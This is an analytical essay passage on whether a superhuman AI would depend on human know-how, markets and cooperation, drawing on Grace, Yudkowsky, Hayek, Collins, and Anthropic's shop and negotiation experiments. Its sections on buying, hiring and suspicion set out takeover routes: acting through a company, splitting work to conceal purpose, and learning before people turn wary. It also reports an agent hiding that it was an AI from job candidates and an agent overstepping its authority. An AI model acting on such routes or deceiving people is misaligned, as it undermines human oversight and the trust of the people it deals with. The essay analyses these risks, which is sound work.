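A related argument compares the burdens of learning from others with those of learning alone. It starts from *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a mathematical model by Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Chudek and Henrich. Simulated creatures are born, learn, migrate between groups, and survive according to how much useful knowledge they have and how great a burden their brains are. They can learn alone (*asocial* learning) or by copying others (*social* learning). Cumulative culture appears only under fairly special conditions. Copying has to be accurate, someone has to discover things worth copying, and extra knowledge has to be useful in the creatures' environment. Better-informed individuals must also have only a modest reproductive advantage, since a large one would favour learning alone.

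Some readers took this to mean that AI systems would need a similar mix of learning alone and then from one another. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the model doesn't support this. Its creatures need to copy one another because the burden of a brain grows faster than its size and because lives are short. An AI doesn't have to age and die, and Shah thinks the cost of an AI system rises roughly in line with its size.

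To put numbers on his example, suppose that a group needs 100 units of knowledge, and that discovering each takes one unit of asocial learning. Suppose also that the resources a brain needs grow with the square of the amount it learns, so that *N* units of learning require *K* × *N*², where *K* is a constant. One brain that discovered everything would need 10,000*K*. A hundred brains that discovered one unit each would need only 100*K* between them. If each brain then added one unit of social learning to pick up what the others had found, it would do two units of learning and need 4*K*. The whole group would then need 400*K*, far less than the single enormous brain.

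If the effort a machine spends on learning grows in proportion to the number of units it learns, 100 units take 100*K* whether one system learns them all or a hundred systems learn one each. Sharing saves no effort, and any copying adds to the total. On these assumptions, it is best to put all the learning in one system.

Shah's reply bears on the claim that no single mind could work out a culture's worth of know-how. It suggests that this may be true of people because of the resources brains require, in which case it need not be true of machines. When a critic objected that AI developers might be short of hardware, Shah answered that a shortage would only raise *K*, which makes everything more expensive without making sharing better value.

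That answer addresses the expense of hardware but not a limit on system size. If nobody can build a system large enough for all 100 units, several systems will have to share. The example also assumes that cost is proportional to size. If a larger model also needs more training data, its total cost will rise faster than its size. The example leaves out time, too. A hundred copies working in parallel could finish much sooner than one system working through the list, so an AI that needs to finish quickly might share its discoveries anyway. None of this recreates the explorers' problem, because copies of an AI can exchange what they learn far more easily than people can.

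Shah expects AI systems to learn from people in practice, because this lets them use what people already know. But he thinks this would take an AI only to about the human level, and that to get further, it would have to learn for itself.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on where intelligence resides

The AI researcher François Chollet took a view close to Levy's in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that human intelligence is "contained not in our brain but in our civilization", meaning books, tools, institutions and other people. He argued that a clever human who grew up alone in the jungle would be a "hairless ape". By the same reasoning, he expected that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person of today.

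Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He responded to the jungle comparison by asking, "It can't eat the Internet?" The case against the analogy is that an AI in the modern world can read nearly everything, while someone who grows up in the jungle has no library. Developers have since trained language models on a large part of the public internet.

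Chollet also pointed to feral children, who grow up without human company and, as he described them, never acquire language or other human behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that children have nearly always grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for a mind that could develop without them. These cases therefore don't show whether human intelligence owes a lot or a little to its surroundings.

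Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from the board game Go. Human players have built up a culture of Go over centuries, and a gifted beginner who had to invent the game's strategy alone would lose to a low-ranked professional. The program AlphaGo began with a large collection of recorded human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, reached a far higher level after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same with reasoning or scientific investigation. He argued that since "we didn't learn from aliens", civilization had also taught itself.

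Go is unusually well suited to learning without human records. Its rules are complete, so a program can play millions of games without touching the outside world and get an accurate result from each one. A simulation of Cooper Creek could have shown Wills whether his flour was nourishing him only if its programmers already knew. People did teach themselves what civilization now knows, but they did so by trying things in the real world, over thousands of years and with many deaths. The earlier AlphaGo was a weaker player, but it is a better model for an AI in a documented civilization because it started from what people had recorded and improved from there.

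The MIRI reply also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains often combine inefficiently because speech links them so slowly. One game is weak evidence for that, and Kasparov himself drew on a lifetime of absorbing what earlier players had discovered. The match better illustrates how one mind that has absorbed a culture deeply can beat many that have absorbed less of it, which is what a superhuman AI would be trying to do.

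Chollet's premise that much of human intelligence lies outside individual brains may help his opponents. The more of it there is in books, software and databases, the more an AI can acquire without studying people. Yudkowsky adds that an AI could be connected to its computing tools much more directly than a person using a keyboard. But Chollet's "civilization" also includes people who build, repair and supply things for one another, and an AI cannot get their cooperation just by copying records.

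### Whether people would look like isolated Tasmanians

In his 2025 conversation with Henrich, Patel used Henrich's own theory to argue that AI could become powerful. Henrich holds that a society's inventiveness depends on its *collective brain*, which is the number of people learning and how well they are connected. Patel argued that AIs could outdo people on both counts, because their population could grow as large as the hardware allowed and they could pass on what they knew without putting it into words. A future AI might hold the whole internet in view at once and study every academic subject to doctoral level, and all its copies would share that knowledge. Patel suggested that humans would seem to such AIs like "those people isolated in Tasmania".

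The comparison refers to Tasmania, one of Henrich's best-known cases. Rising seas separated the island from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Henrich has argued that the islanders then lost complex tools because too few people remained in contact to maintain the skills, though some archaeologists disagree. Patel's version reverses the roles in the lost-explorer analogy by making humans the ones cut off from the larger store of know-how.

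Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to enlarge the collective brain, but had no strong opinions about how far this would go. One of his several worries was that many innovations come from chance meetings. He cited research that tracked people's phones in Silicon Valley and found that companies were more likely to cite each other's patents when their employees went to the same coffee shops. Patel answered that an AI could in effect meet everybody at once. That seems right for published work, which an AI can learn about without the coffee shop, but people there also mention things they would never publish.

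Another worry was that a system that copies perfectly would lose a source of novelty, because a huge number of innovations began as copying mistakes that happened to work better than the original. Patel remarked that language models' tendency to make things up, which people had long complained about, might be a kind of creativity, and Henrich allowed that there could be a way to harness it. Random variation is easy to add to a computer program, but telling the rare useful mistake from the many useless ones is harder and requires good feedback.

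Henrich also asked how developers would deal with running out of training data. This is a serious problem for the view that records make the difference. Existing human writing gives an AI an enormous head start, but the AI can use it up. After that, new know-how has to come from new human work or the AI's own experiments and reasoning.

His point about shocks is less troubling. Economic crises, bad weather, wars and pandemics constantly disturb human societies and bring new information, and he feared that a society of AIs might be too uniform and sheltered to benefit from them. A closed society of identical AIs might well stagnate, but an AI working among people would face the same pandemics and market crashes as they do, and would probably have better data about them.

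One of Henrich's examples was an institution, the European family. He argues that one branch of Christianity gradually turned European families into small monogamous households, and that this changed how the societies worked. He was not sure that an AI would have thought of it. On his account, no person planned it either, and it emerged over centuries as societies with different customs fared differently. Patel replied that AIs could speed up this kind of search. If a company such as SpaceX consisted of AIs, its owners could copy the whole organization a thousand times, or try many versions with different cultures and keep the best. Henrich thought that a perfect copy might stop working within a decade as everything around it changed, but that running many different versions could solve this.

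Copying solves the part of the problem that human companies find hardest, reproducing a culture that works, but it does much less to shorten the wait for results. A thousand versions of a rocket company would still have to build and launch rockets before anyone knew which culture was best, and a new form of family might need a generation or more to show its effects.

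## The view that the analogy holds in part: an AI can read the records but depends on people and markets

On this view, the lost-explorer analogy holds in part because an AI would still depend on people, much as King depended on the Yandruwandha. It would have the records the explorers lacked, since it can read nearly everything people have written down, but it would have to get most other things from them by trade or favour. For example, a superhuman AI that wanted to try out a thousand versions of a rocket company would need launch sites, fuel and a government's permission, all of which people control.

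### Alice and Bob

The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for weaknesses in the argument that superhuman AI would probably take control of the future from people. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) She uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and several of her points depend on that definition.

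She compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Bob's comforts took a lot of intelligence to produce, but hardly any of it was his. They come largely from cumulative culture, and from the banks and messaging systems he uses to deal with strangers. Alice might have had only an occasional meeting of several tribes.

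Henrich and Levy could accept all of this, but Bob's case adds to the explorers' by showing that people can benefit from know-how they lack. Bob doesn't know how to make his electronics and probably couldn't explain how they work. He never learned his culture's know-how the way a Netsilik hunter did, but his place in a society where other people know these things is enough to get him what he wants.

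To do as well as Bob, an AI would need both information and a place in society. Grace thinks it could probably get the information. She notes that reading the internet might not be enough, because people also copy customs and learn from one another directly. A factory's owner also benefits from its builders' thinking, which they may never have written down. But AIs could use these sources too, if people gave them the same opportunities as humans. Her best guess is that AIs would draw on humanity's information more easily than people do, and would also coordinate better.

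The comparison between Alice and Bob shows how much a person's society matters, but not that intelligence matters little among people who share a society. Grace relies on rougher evidence for that second claim. People with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the club for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. One could object that humans are too alike for us to learn much about a far greater intelligence by comparing them. Grace answers with chess, where the human range is fairly wide. About 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best players from the worst, while perhaps 400 to 2,800 separate amateur play from random moves.

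But chess also suggests that intelligence can be decisive, because a player with a 2,000-point rating advantage wins practically every game. Perhaps Mensa has so little power because people in society, unlike chess players, don't start with equal resources. An AI could plan far better than anyone else and still start with hardly any resources.

### What people let an AI do

An agent's *standing* is what a society lets it do, such as own property, sign contracts, hold office or be believed. Grace points out that Bob's power would depend enormously on whether he was employed, a citizen or the president. She leaves open whether people would grant AIs the same standing as humans, but gives several reasons to doubt it.

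An AI may not be paid for useful work, so it may be unable to save and invest wages as a person can. It would presumably work without wages, and the money would go to its owners. Grace allows that it might gain some influence on the side, for instance by writing an advertisement that sells the product while slightly furthering its own aims, but that is a slow way to become powerful.

Employers also have reason not to trust AIs. If an AI's aims differ slightly from its employer's, its work is worth less to the employer. Even if their aims match exactly, the employer may be unable to check this and so may prefer a less capable person or a simpler tool. Grace thinks an AI's advantages might still outweigh these drawbacks.

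An AI could get around some of these obstacles by acting through a company, which can own property, sign contracts and go to court even though it is not human. If an obliging director let it run the company, the AI could use all these powers, although the director could withdraw them. Owners also have a reason to hand over authority, because checking every decision takes up the time that the AI was supposed to save. Grace herself says that AIs might take power in the long run if they became more capable and nothing else changed.

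### The reply by Jenner and Treutlein

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that most of the gaps Grace finds in the argument for AI risk close if the argument takes a slightly different form. In their version, people will keep building more capable systems until some of them could overpower humanity, so it doesn't much matter whether the first superhuman systems are too weak to take over. They expect this because people want to do very difficult things, such as preventing all diseases, and because competition makes other tasks harder. For example, if one political party uses an AI to place election advertisements, the other party needs an AI that can beat it.

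If they are right, a lack of standing would delay an AI but not stop it. However, they assume that enough intelligence would eventually make up for this, and say little about how. In the discussion that followed, a reader raised roughly this problem, arguing that as long as people own most of the property, an AI's best course might be to work for them. The reader added that an AI would need more and more ability to take over, because people would get better at controlling AIs and could use some AIs to watch others. One of the two authors agreed that their reply had not dealt with this well.

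He was also concerned that if AI improved very rapidly, it could outgrow society's arrangements before people could adapt them, though he conceded that nobody has an airtight argument that this will happen. He put more weight on a slower possibility, in which AIs appear to obey the law and people still nominally own the whole economy, but find it increasingly hard to get the results they want.

In this slower possibility, the AIs gain influence because people keep giving them work and authority, each time for a sensible reason. This fits Grace's account because no AI has to be clever enough to do without standing.

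### What a price passes on

Grace's Bob gets most of what he needs by paying for it. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explains why this works even though Bob knows so little. Hayek was arguing against central planning, in which one authority directs the whole economy. He thought well-chosen experts might well have the best scientific knowledge but would still lack *local knowledge*, facts about a particular time, place or organization that may be known only to the people there. His examples include a shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and a manager who knows of a machine that is idle part of the time. Such facts change from day to day, and statistics leave them out because statisticians have to lump unlike things together.

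Hayek uses the market for tin to show how people can act on facts they don't know. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin. A few traders hear about it and bid more for the available tin. The price rises, which gives everyone else who uses tin a reason to use less. A cannery might switch to glass jars, for example, which makes glass a little more expensive, so people who use glass use less too. The effect spreads to the other substitutes for tin and then to the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why.

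A buyer benefits from the seller's know-how without having to learn it. If a shop at Cooper Creek had sold dried fish and properly prepared nardoo, Burke could have bought food without understanding nets, grinding or vitamins. Similarly, an AI that can pay for laboratory equipment can use the skill of the people who made it without learning that skill itself.

But a price leaves out a lot of information. Hayek thought it a great merit of the price system that users of tin need not know what made it scarce. A cannery can do without knowing, but someone who wants to control the tin trade has more reason to know, because a closed mine may reopen next month while a valuable new use may last for decades. Buyers also can't learn from a price how to make the product, so they have to keep buying it. The price may not reflect quality, either. Badly prepared nardoo could have sold for the same price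 as good nardoo for some time before anyone fell ill.

Hayek also says that other people can use someone's local knowledge only if they leave the decisions that depend on it to that person, or make them with that person's active cooperation. The shipper's knowledge of half-empty steamers is valuable because he acts on it this week. An AI could perhaps collect many such facts with sensors and company databases, which nobody had in 1945, but it would still need the shipper or the database's owner to give it access.

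Prices also do not show a buyer's purpose. Users of tin do not find out who wants the extra metal or why, so an AI with an alarming plan could buy tin as easily as a cannery could. It would lose this cover if it bought enough to make traders curious, or if it wanted goods whose sellers have to question buyers.

### Buying, hiring and being taught

The lost explorers who survived used other people's knowledge in three ways. King got prepared nardoo in exchange for favours, the British team that rescued Strain's party relied on Cuna guides, and Amundsen persuaded the Netsilik to teach him. An AI could likewise buy a product, hire an expert or find a teacher.

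Buying requires the least trust. The buyer needs money and an account to pay from, and for most goods nobody asks why the buyer wants them. The seller learns the item, the quantity and the delivery address. A single order rarely shows what the goods are for, though a bank or large supplier that sees hundreds of orders may be able to work it out.

Hiring an expert reveals more, because an AI has to describe the task and needs a person or company that can legally employ people and be sued if it doesn't pay. The AI could try to hide its purpose by dividing the project among many contractors, so that none saw the whole. But an expert who doesn't know what the work is for can't warn that the plan will fail. Anyone who knew what Wills was looking for could have told him that nardoo does not grow on trees.

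Being taught usually takes the most trust, because the teacher gives up an advantage and often gets little in return. The pupil also reveals, by asking questions, what they don't know and what they hope to do. A master craftsman may happily sell a thousand chairs to a stranger he would never teach. Some people refuse to teach because they want to keep a secret, which is a separate problem. But teaching is the only one of these arrangements that ends the dependence, as it did for Amundsen.

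AI systems have an unusual advantage in learning from people, who explain things to them all the time without thinking of it as teaching. Someone who wants help with a faulty machine or a difficult colleague has to describe the situation first, so the AI gets this information without having to build a personal relationship. But a model normally can't use the information after the conversation ends unless its developer stores the conversation or trains on it.

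### AI agents that buy, sell and hire

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested how an AI copes with real customers and suppliers. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The AI shopkeeper, which the staff called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices, message customers, email wholesalers and ask for help with restocking. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

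In the first phase, which used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claudius was good at finding information. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It was much worse at dealing with people. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers talked it into discounts, and after one pointed out that these made no sense, it announced a plan to stop but was offering them again within days. For a time it told people to send their payments to an account it had made up. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run one.

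By December 2025 the shop was doing much better. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and had given Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. The business had spread to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. They are a small example of cumulative culture, since a checklist lets a shopkeeper use what somebody else learned from an earlier mistake.

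A second AI, which acted as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents sharing an underlying model and its blind spots. This weakens the idea that an AI could replace human colleagues by running more copies of itself.

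Claudius also kept running into limits on what it was allowed to do. It could not make payments, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before each purchase. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour. Another employee had to point out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. On another occasion, Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree a price for onions to be bought months later, until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The law was on the public record, but in this case access to records did not help until a person mentioned it.

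We can infer little about a superhuman AI from Claudius's poor bargaining, which was a weakness of particular models and had already shrunk a good deal in the months between the two phases. The limits on paying and hiring are better evidence for the mixed view because even a cleverer model would have needed Anthropic to remove them.

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Luna hired two full-time workers, but according to Fortune (2026) their legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. So Luna can choose staff only because a company legally employs them. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's account, Luna chose not to tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them.

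The company also opened a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Mona could buy freely from the wholesaler, but it relied on the paid kitchen staff for useful local knowledge, which they shared willingly.

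In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bargained with one another on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each of them got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated in ordinary language without consulting anyone. In the market whose results were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

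Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling the same item, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Those differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the deals almost equally fair whichever model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

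This suggests that a better negotiator could gain steadily from people who don't notice. The study was small, and its volunteers worked for the same company and had little reason to be suspicious, so a market of wary strangers might be harder to exploit. Each agent also acted for a human who owned the goods and kept the proceeds. Anthropic says that legal and policy frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf don't exist yet.

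### If people suspected a bid for power

In all these cases, people helped an AI with something ordinary, such as running a shop or selling a bicycle. An AI seeking a decisive strategic advantage would also need a great deal of help, and some of the people helping might begin to wonder what their help was for.

Grace describes a future in which people's suspicion keeps AIs weak. The AIs own no property and have no vote, and hardly anyone considers their wishes. They are very persuasive, though, so there is a constant risk that they will move people to give them power by claiming to be an oppressed minority. The main safeguard is that people widely understand what the AIs are after. Her account therefore relies on the suspicion being both correct and common. Elsewhere she suggests that if advertising gets much better, people might soon get much better at resisting it, and they might learn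 to resist an AI's pleas in the same way.

Help was easy to withdraw at Cooper Creek because Burke depended on a single community that could see what he was doing. An AI in a modern economy could have thousands of suppliers who had never heard of one another. A wholesaler who had read about a dangerous AI would have no simple way to tell whether an order came from that AI, especially if it was placed through an ordinary company. Job candidates who, like Luna's, did not know they were dealing with an AI could not refuse on principle to work for one.

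A few organizations would be much better placed to act, above all those that run the AI's computers, hold its accounts and lend it their legal standing. During Project Vend, the staff voted on a name for the chief executive agent. Claudius apparently confused this with choosing an actual chief executive, and announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the project took back control, which they could do because they ran the whole system and had nothing to lose by interrupting it. But in other cases the crucial decision could fall to a company that earned most of its income from an AI. That company would have the strongest motive to keep cooperating, and might find reasons to doubt the evidence.

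Some people might keep helping an AI after they knew what it wanted, because it paid them well or because they expected it to win. They would have to worry whether it would keep its promises. The reader who challenged Jenner and Treutlein compared this to a military coup, in which each plotter relies on others who are already breaking their word to the government. Many coups fail because the plotters don't trust each other, but some succeed.

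If people became suspicious of the AI, suppliers could stop delivering and hired experts could resign, but the AI would keep what it had already learned, and every copy of it might have that knowledge. An AI that expected people to turn against it would therefore have reason to learn as much as it could while they still thought of it as a helpful assistant. If it needed people for electricity, spare parts and repairs, it would remain vulnerable to losing their goodwill until it could get all of these without them.

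If an AI openly bid for power while it still needed those supplies, cooperation would probably break down fairly quickly. The slow loss of control that worried Jenner and Treutlein is harder to stop this way, because the AIs may never do anything their customers would recognize as a bid for power.

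## How much practical knowledge is never written down

An AI that expected people to turn against it would need to learn beforehand whatever they knew but had not written down. Nobody can measure how much that is. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought it was a great deal, and wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd of thousands but cannot say how they do it.

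Computers can now recognize faces too, although nobody wrote down the rules people use. Engineers trained the computers on large collections of labelled photographs. So knowledge that people can't put into words may still leave traces that a machine can learn from. Whether knowledge leaves such traces depends partly on why people don't express it.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

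In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps people from explaining it. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort, but don't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realize that a listener needs to know it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, such as the rules of its language or its habits in traffic.

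Most skills combine all three. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but how far a loaf can depart from the ideal depends on what people in the baker's society will accept.

Relational knowledge is the easiest for an AI to recover. Someone else may have written it down, and an AI that knows what to ask can often get it by asking. Asking works badly when neither side realizes that a detail matters. Video might help then, especially if an AI could compare many recordings of successful and failed attempts, but someone has to have made them. *A little knowledge*, a 2014 *Nature* editorial, describes a journal that requires scientists to film their techniques. It also reports the researchers James Revill and Catherine Jefferson's argument that communications technology is making tacit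 knowledge in the life sciences explicit. It still describes the hardest details to pass on as those that neither teacher nor pupil recognizes.

Asking people about their somatic knowledge is of little use because they don't have an answer. Cameras and motion sensors can record how a skilled hand moves, and force sensors can record how hard it presses. An AI would then need a body to practise with, and a robot hand with different joints could not simply replay the recording. But the robot might not need to copy human movements, just as a factory machine can knead dough without imitating a baker's wrists. Collins thinks it is a mistake to judge how far knowledge can be made explicit by how it feels to people, because how it feels depends on the bodies they happen to have.

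Collins thinks that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, at least "as far as we can foresee". People acquire collective knowledge by living among others who have it. One of his main examples of it is language, yet language models have learned to write fluently from text. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne accept that such systems come much closer to being part of human society than earlier AI did. They argue that a gap remains because new scientific knowledge begins mostly in conversations within small groups of experts, and the models cannot or currently do not access those conversations.

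Collins and Thorne's main evidence comes from gravitational-wave physics. Collins sent a few physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of building detectors. It looked professional, but the physicists recognized it as fringe science and did not follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the style seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne attribute these judgements largely to years of talking with other experts.

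An AI could look up some of this, including the author's record and the journal's citations, but it would have to judge how much self-citation is too much. Collins and Thorne also count emails and text messages between colleagues as conversation. If a laboratory let an AI read staff email and sit in on meetings, the AI could follow much of the discussion, so part of the gap comes from a lack of permission. Collins and Thorne expect machines to do better in fields such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so fully about methods that progress consists largely of solving predefined puzzles.

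The sociologist Stephen Turner argues in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting, not that a group holds knowledge of its own. If Turner is right, an AI might acquire tacit knowledge by interacting with enough individuals, and some systems already talk to millions of people. But most of those conversations don't involve people practicing a skill together, as bakers do when they judge a loaf.

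### Copying the TEA laser

Collins began with a case in which it was easy to tell who had the know-how. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure, and other laboratories wanted one. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven laboratories there that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited five laboratories in North America.

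Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser using written sources alone, although several had tried and there was a considerable literature by then. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory that already had one, or through staff who moved between laboratories. The source had to be someone who had built a working laser. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had "all the particulars" but had never built one.

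In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one detail that visitors to a successful laboratory picked up. The circuit diagrams showed a large, heavy capacitor, which anyone working from a diagram would naturally put on the bench. That made the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode too long. A long wire has high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, so the laser would not work. The visitors saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and built the same thing.

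This knowledge was tacit only because nobody had realized that it mattered. The effect of a long wire is ordinary physics, so an AI that calculated how the whole apparatus would behave might have found the fault without visiting anyone. Skilled physicists could have done the same and didn't, but they had far less time and patience than an AI would for checking every part of a diagram.

Contact between laboratories did not always pass on the right knowledge. One laboratory that already had a laser gave out equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this found it impossible. Another had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked well. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months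 and £2,000.

The builders did not fully understand their own lasers. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. A British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up. An AI could not have learned the explanation by reading or asking questions, because nobody had one.

This study is limited evidence of how much practical knowledge is never written down. Collins found that the early articles were written mainly to establish who had built the laser first, and some left things out on purpose. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers. The American laboratory that tried to follow it began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances, and when Collins wrote, he did not know whether the attempt would succeed. He has since said that much of the missing knowledge was relational, so a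 fuller account could have supplied it.

He also accepted that someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything. Laboratories in Britain and France were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building one of the more advanced versions. For an AI that could run its own experiments, a six-month delay from not having a teacher might be fairly minor.

### The sapphire measurements

Another of Collins's cases shows more clearly what people learn by working together. Physicists wanted to make the mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors from a material with a high *quality factor*, or Q, meaning that its vibrations die away slowly. A team at Moscow State University had claimed for about twenty years that sapphire had a Q of up to 400 million at room temperature. Until summer 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, though groups at Caltech, Stanford,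 Perth and Glasgow had tried.

To take the measurement, a physicist hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating, and times how quickly the vibration fades. Friction anywhere in the apparatus makes the vibration fade sooner and gives a reading that is too low.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes the Glasgow group's attempts to repeat the result. Some members spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks working alone on a crystal Chekhov had left behind, trying twenty ways of hanging it, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and said the crystal was not as good as he had thought. He returned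 with another in 1999, and after another week of work they measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow physicists learned several things from watching Chekhov. He hung the crystal on fine silk where they had used steel piano wire, and he kept the thread very short. He didn't wait for the best possible vacuum on trial runs, which halved the two and a half hours they had spent pumping before each measurement. He adjusted the clamp repeatedly by tiny amounts. He also greased the thread, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

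Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow team recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal, and included a diagram of a crystal on a short thread. But a reader could easily have taken the diagram as a rough sketch, and words can't specify exactly how much grease to use. The Glasgow physicists learned to judge the amount from the band it left on the crystal. An AI with a good camera and enough labelled attempts could probably learn this too, much as computers learned to recognize faces.

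The shorter account in Nature presents grease from the Russian's skin as the missing ingredient. That resembles the popular story about nardoo, in which one secret step would have saved Burke. According to Collins, lard also worked, and the grease was one of several things that mattered. In July 1999 an Australian group reported repeating the result independently with tungsten wire, so it was possible without working with the Russians.

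The Glasgow group most valued learning patience from Chekhov. Before they met him, they would run the experiment several times in a morning, get the same Q each time, and be tempted to accept it. Chekhov would spend days making small changes before he believed a reading. The visits also gave them reason to trust the Moscow results, so they kept going through months of failure.

An AI might not need to learn patience as people do, but it would need to know how difficult a task was to decide when to stop trying. That difficulty is simple to write down. Collins recommends that scientists report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it usually takes after practice. A reader who had failed ten times would then know whether to worry.

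### Weapons programmes and a chip factory

A few people can build a laser that fits in one room, but the know-how for larger projects is spread across many more people. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. People could still read the physics, but to build the weapons again they would partly have to reinvent them.

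The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarizes evidence that is mainly historical. A physicist inside the American programme passed the Soviet Union a detailed description of a design. The Soviet programme had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but still took four years to copy the weapon, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain's own attempt also took longer than the original, although British scientists had worked on the American project.

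The Soviet delay was only partly due to tacit knowledge, because war had devastated the country and producing the materials took a massive effort. The British delay is harder to attribute to missing documents or a lack of experienced people. But the American laboratory had needed several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, so a few returning scientists could have brought back only part of the know-how. Both countries eventually succeeded, and Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that someone prepared to take short cuts might produce a crude weapon reasonably quickly. Their argument is therefore about delay, and applies more to sophisticated weapons than to crude ones.

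*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) later applies this idea to disarmament, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of permanently dismantling a weapons programme, alongside changes to its materials and institutions. On this view, know-how can disappear from a documented civilization even if the documents survive, much as the Polar Inuit remembered kayaks but could not make them.

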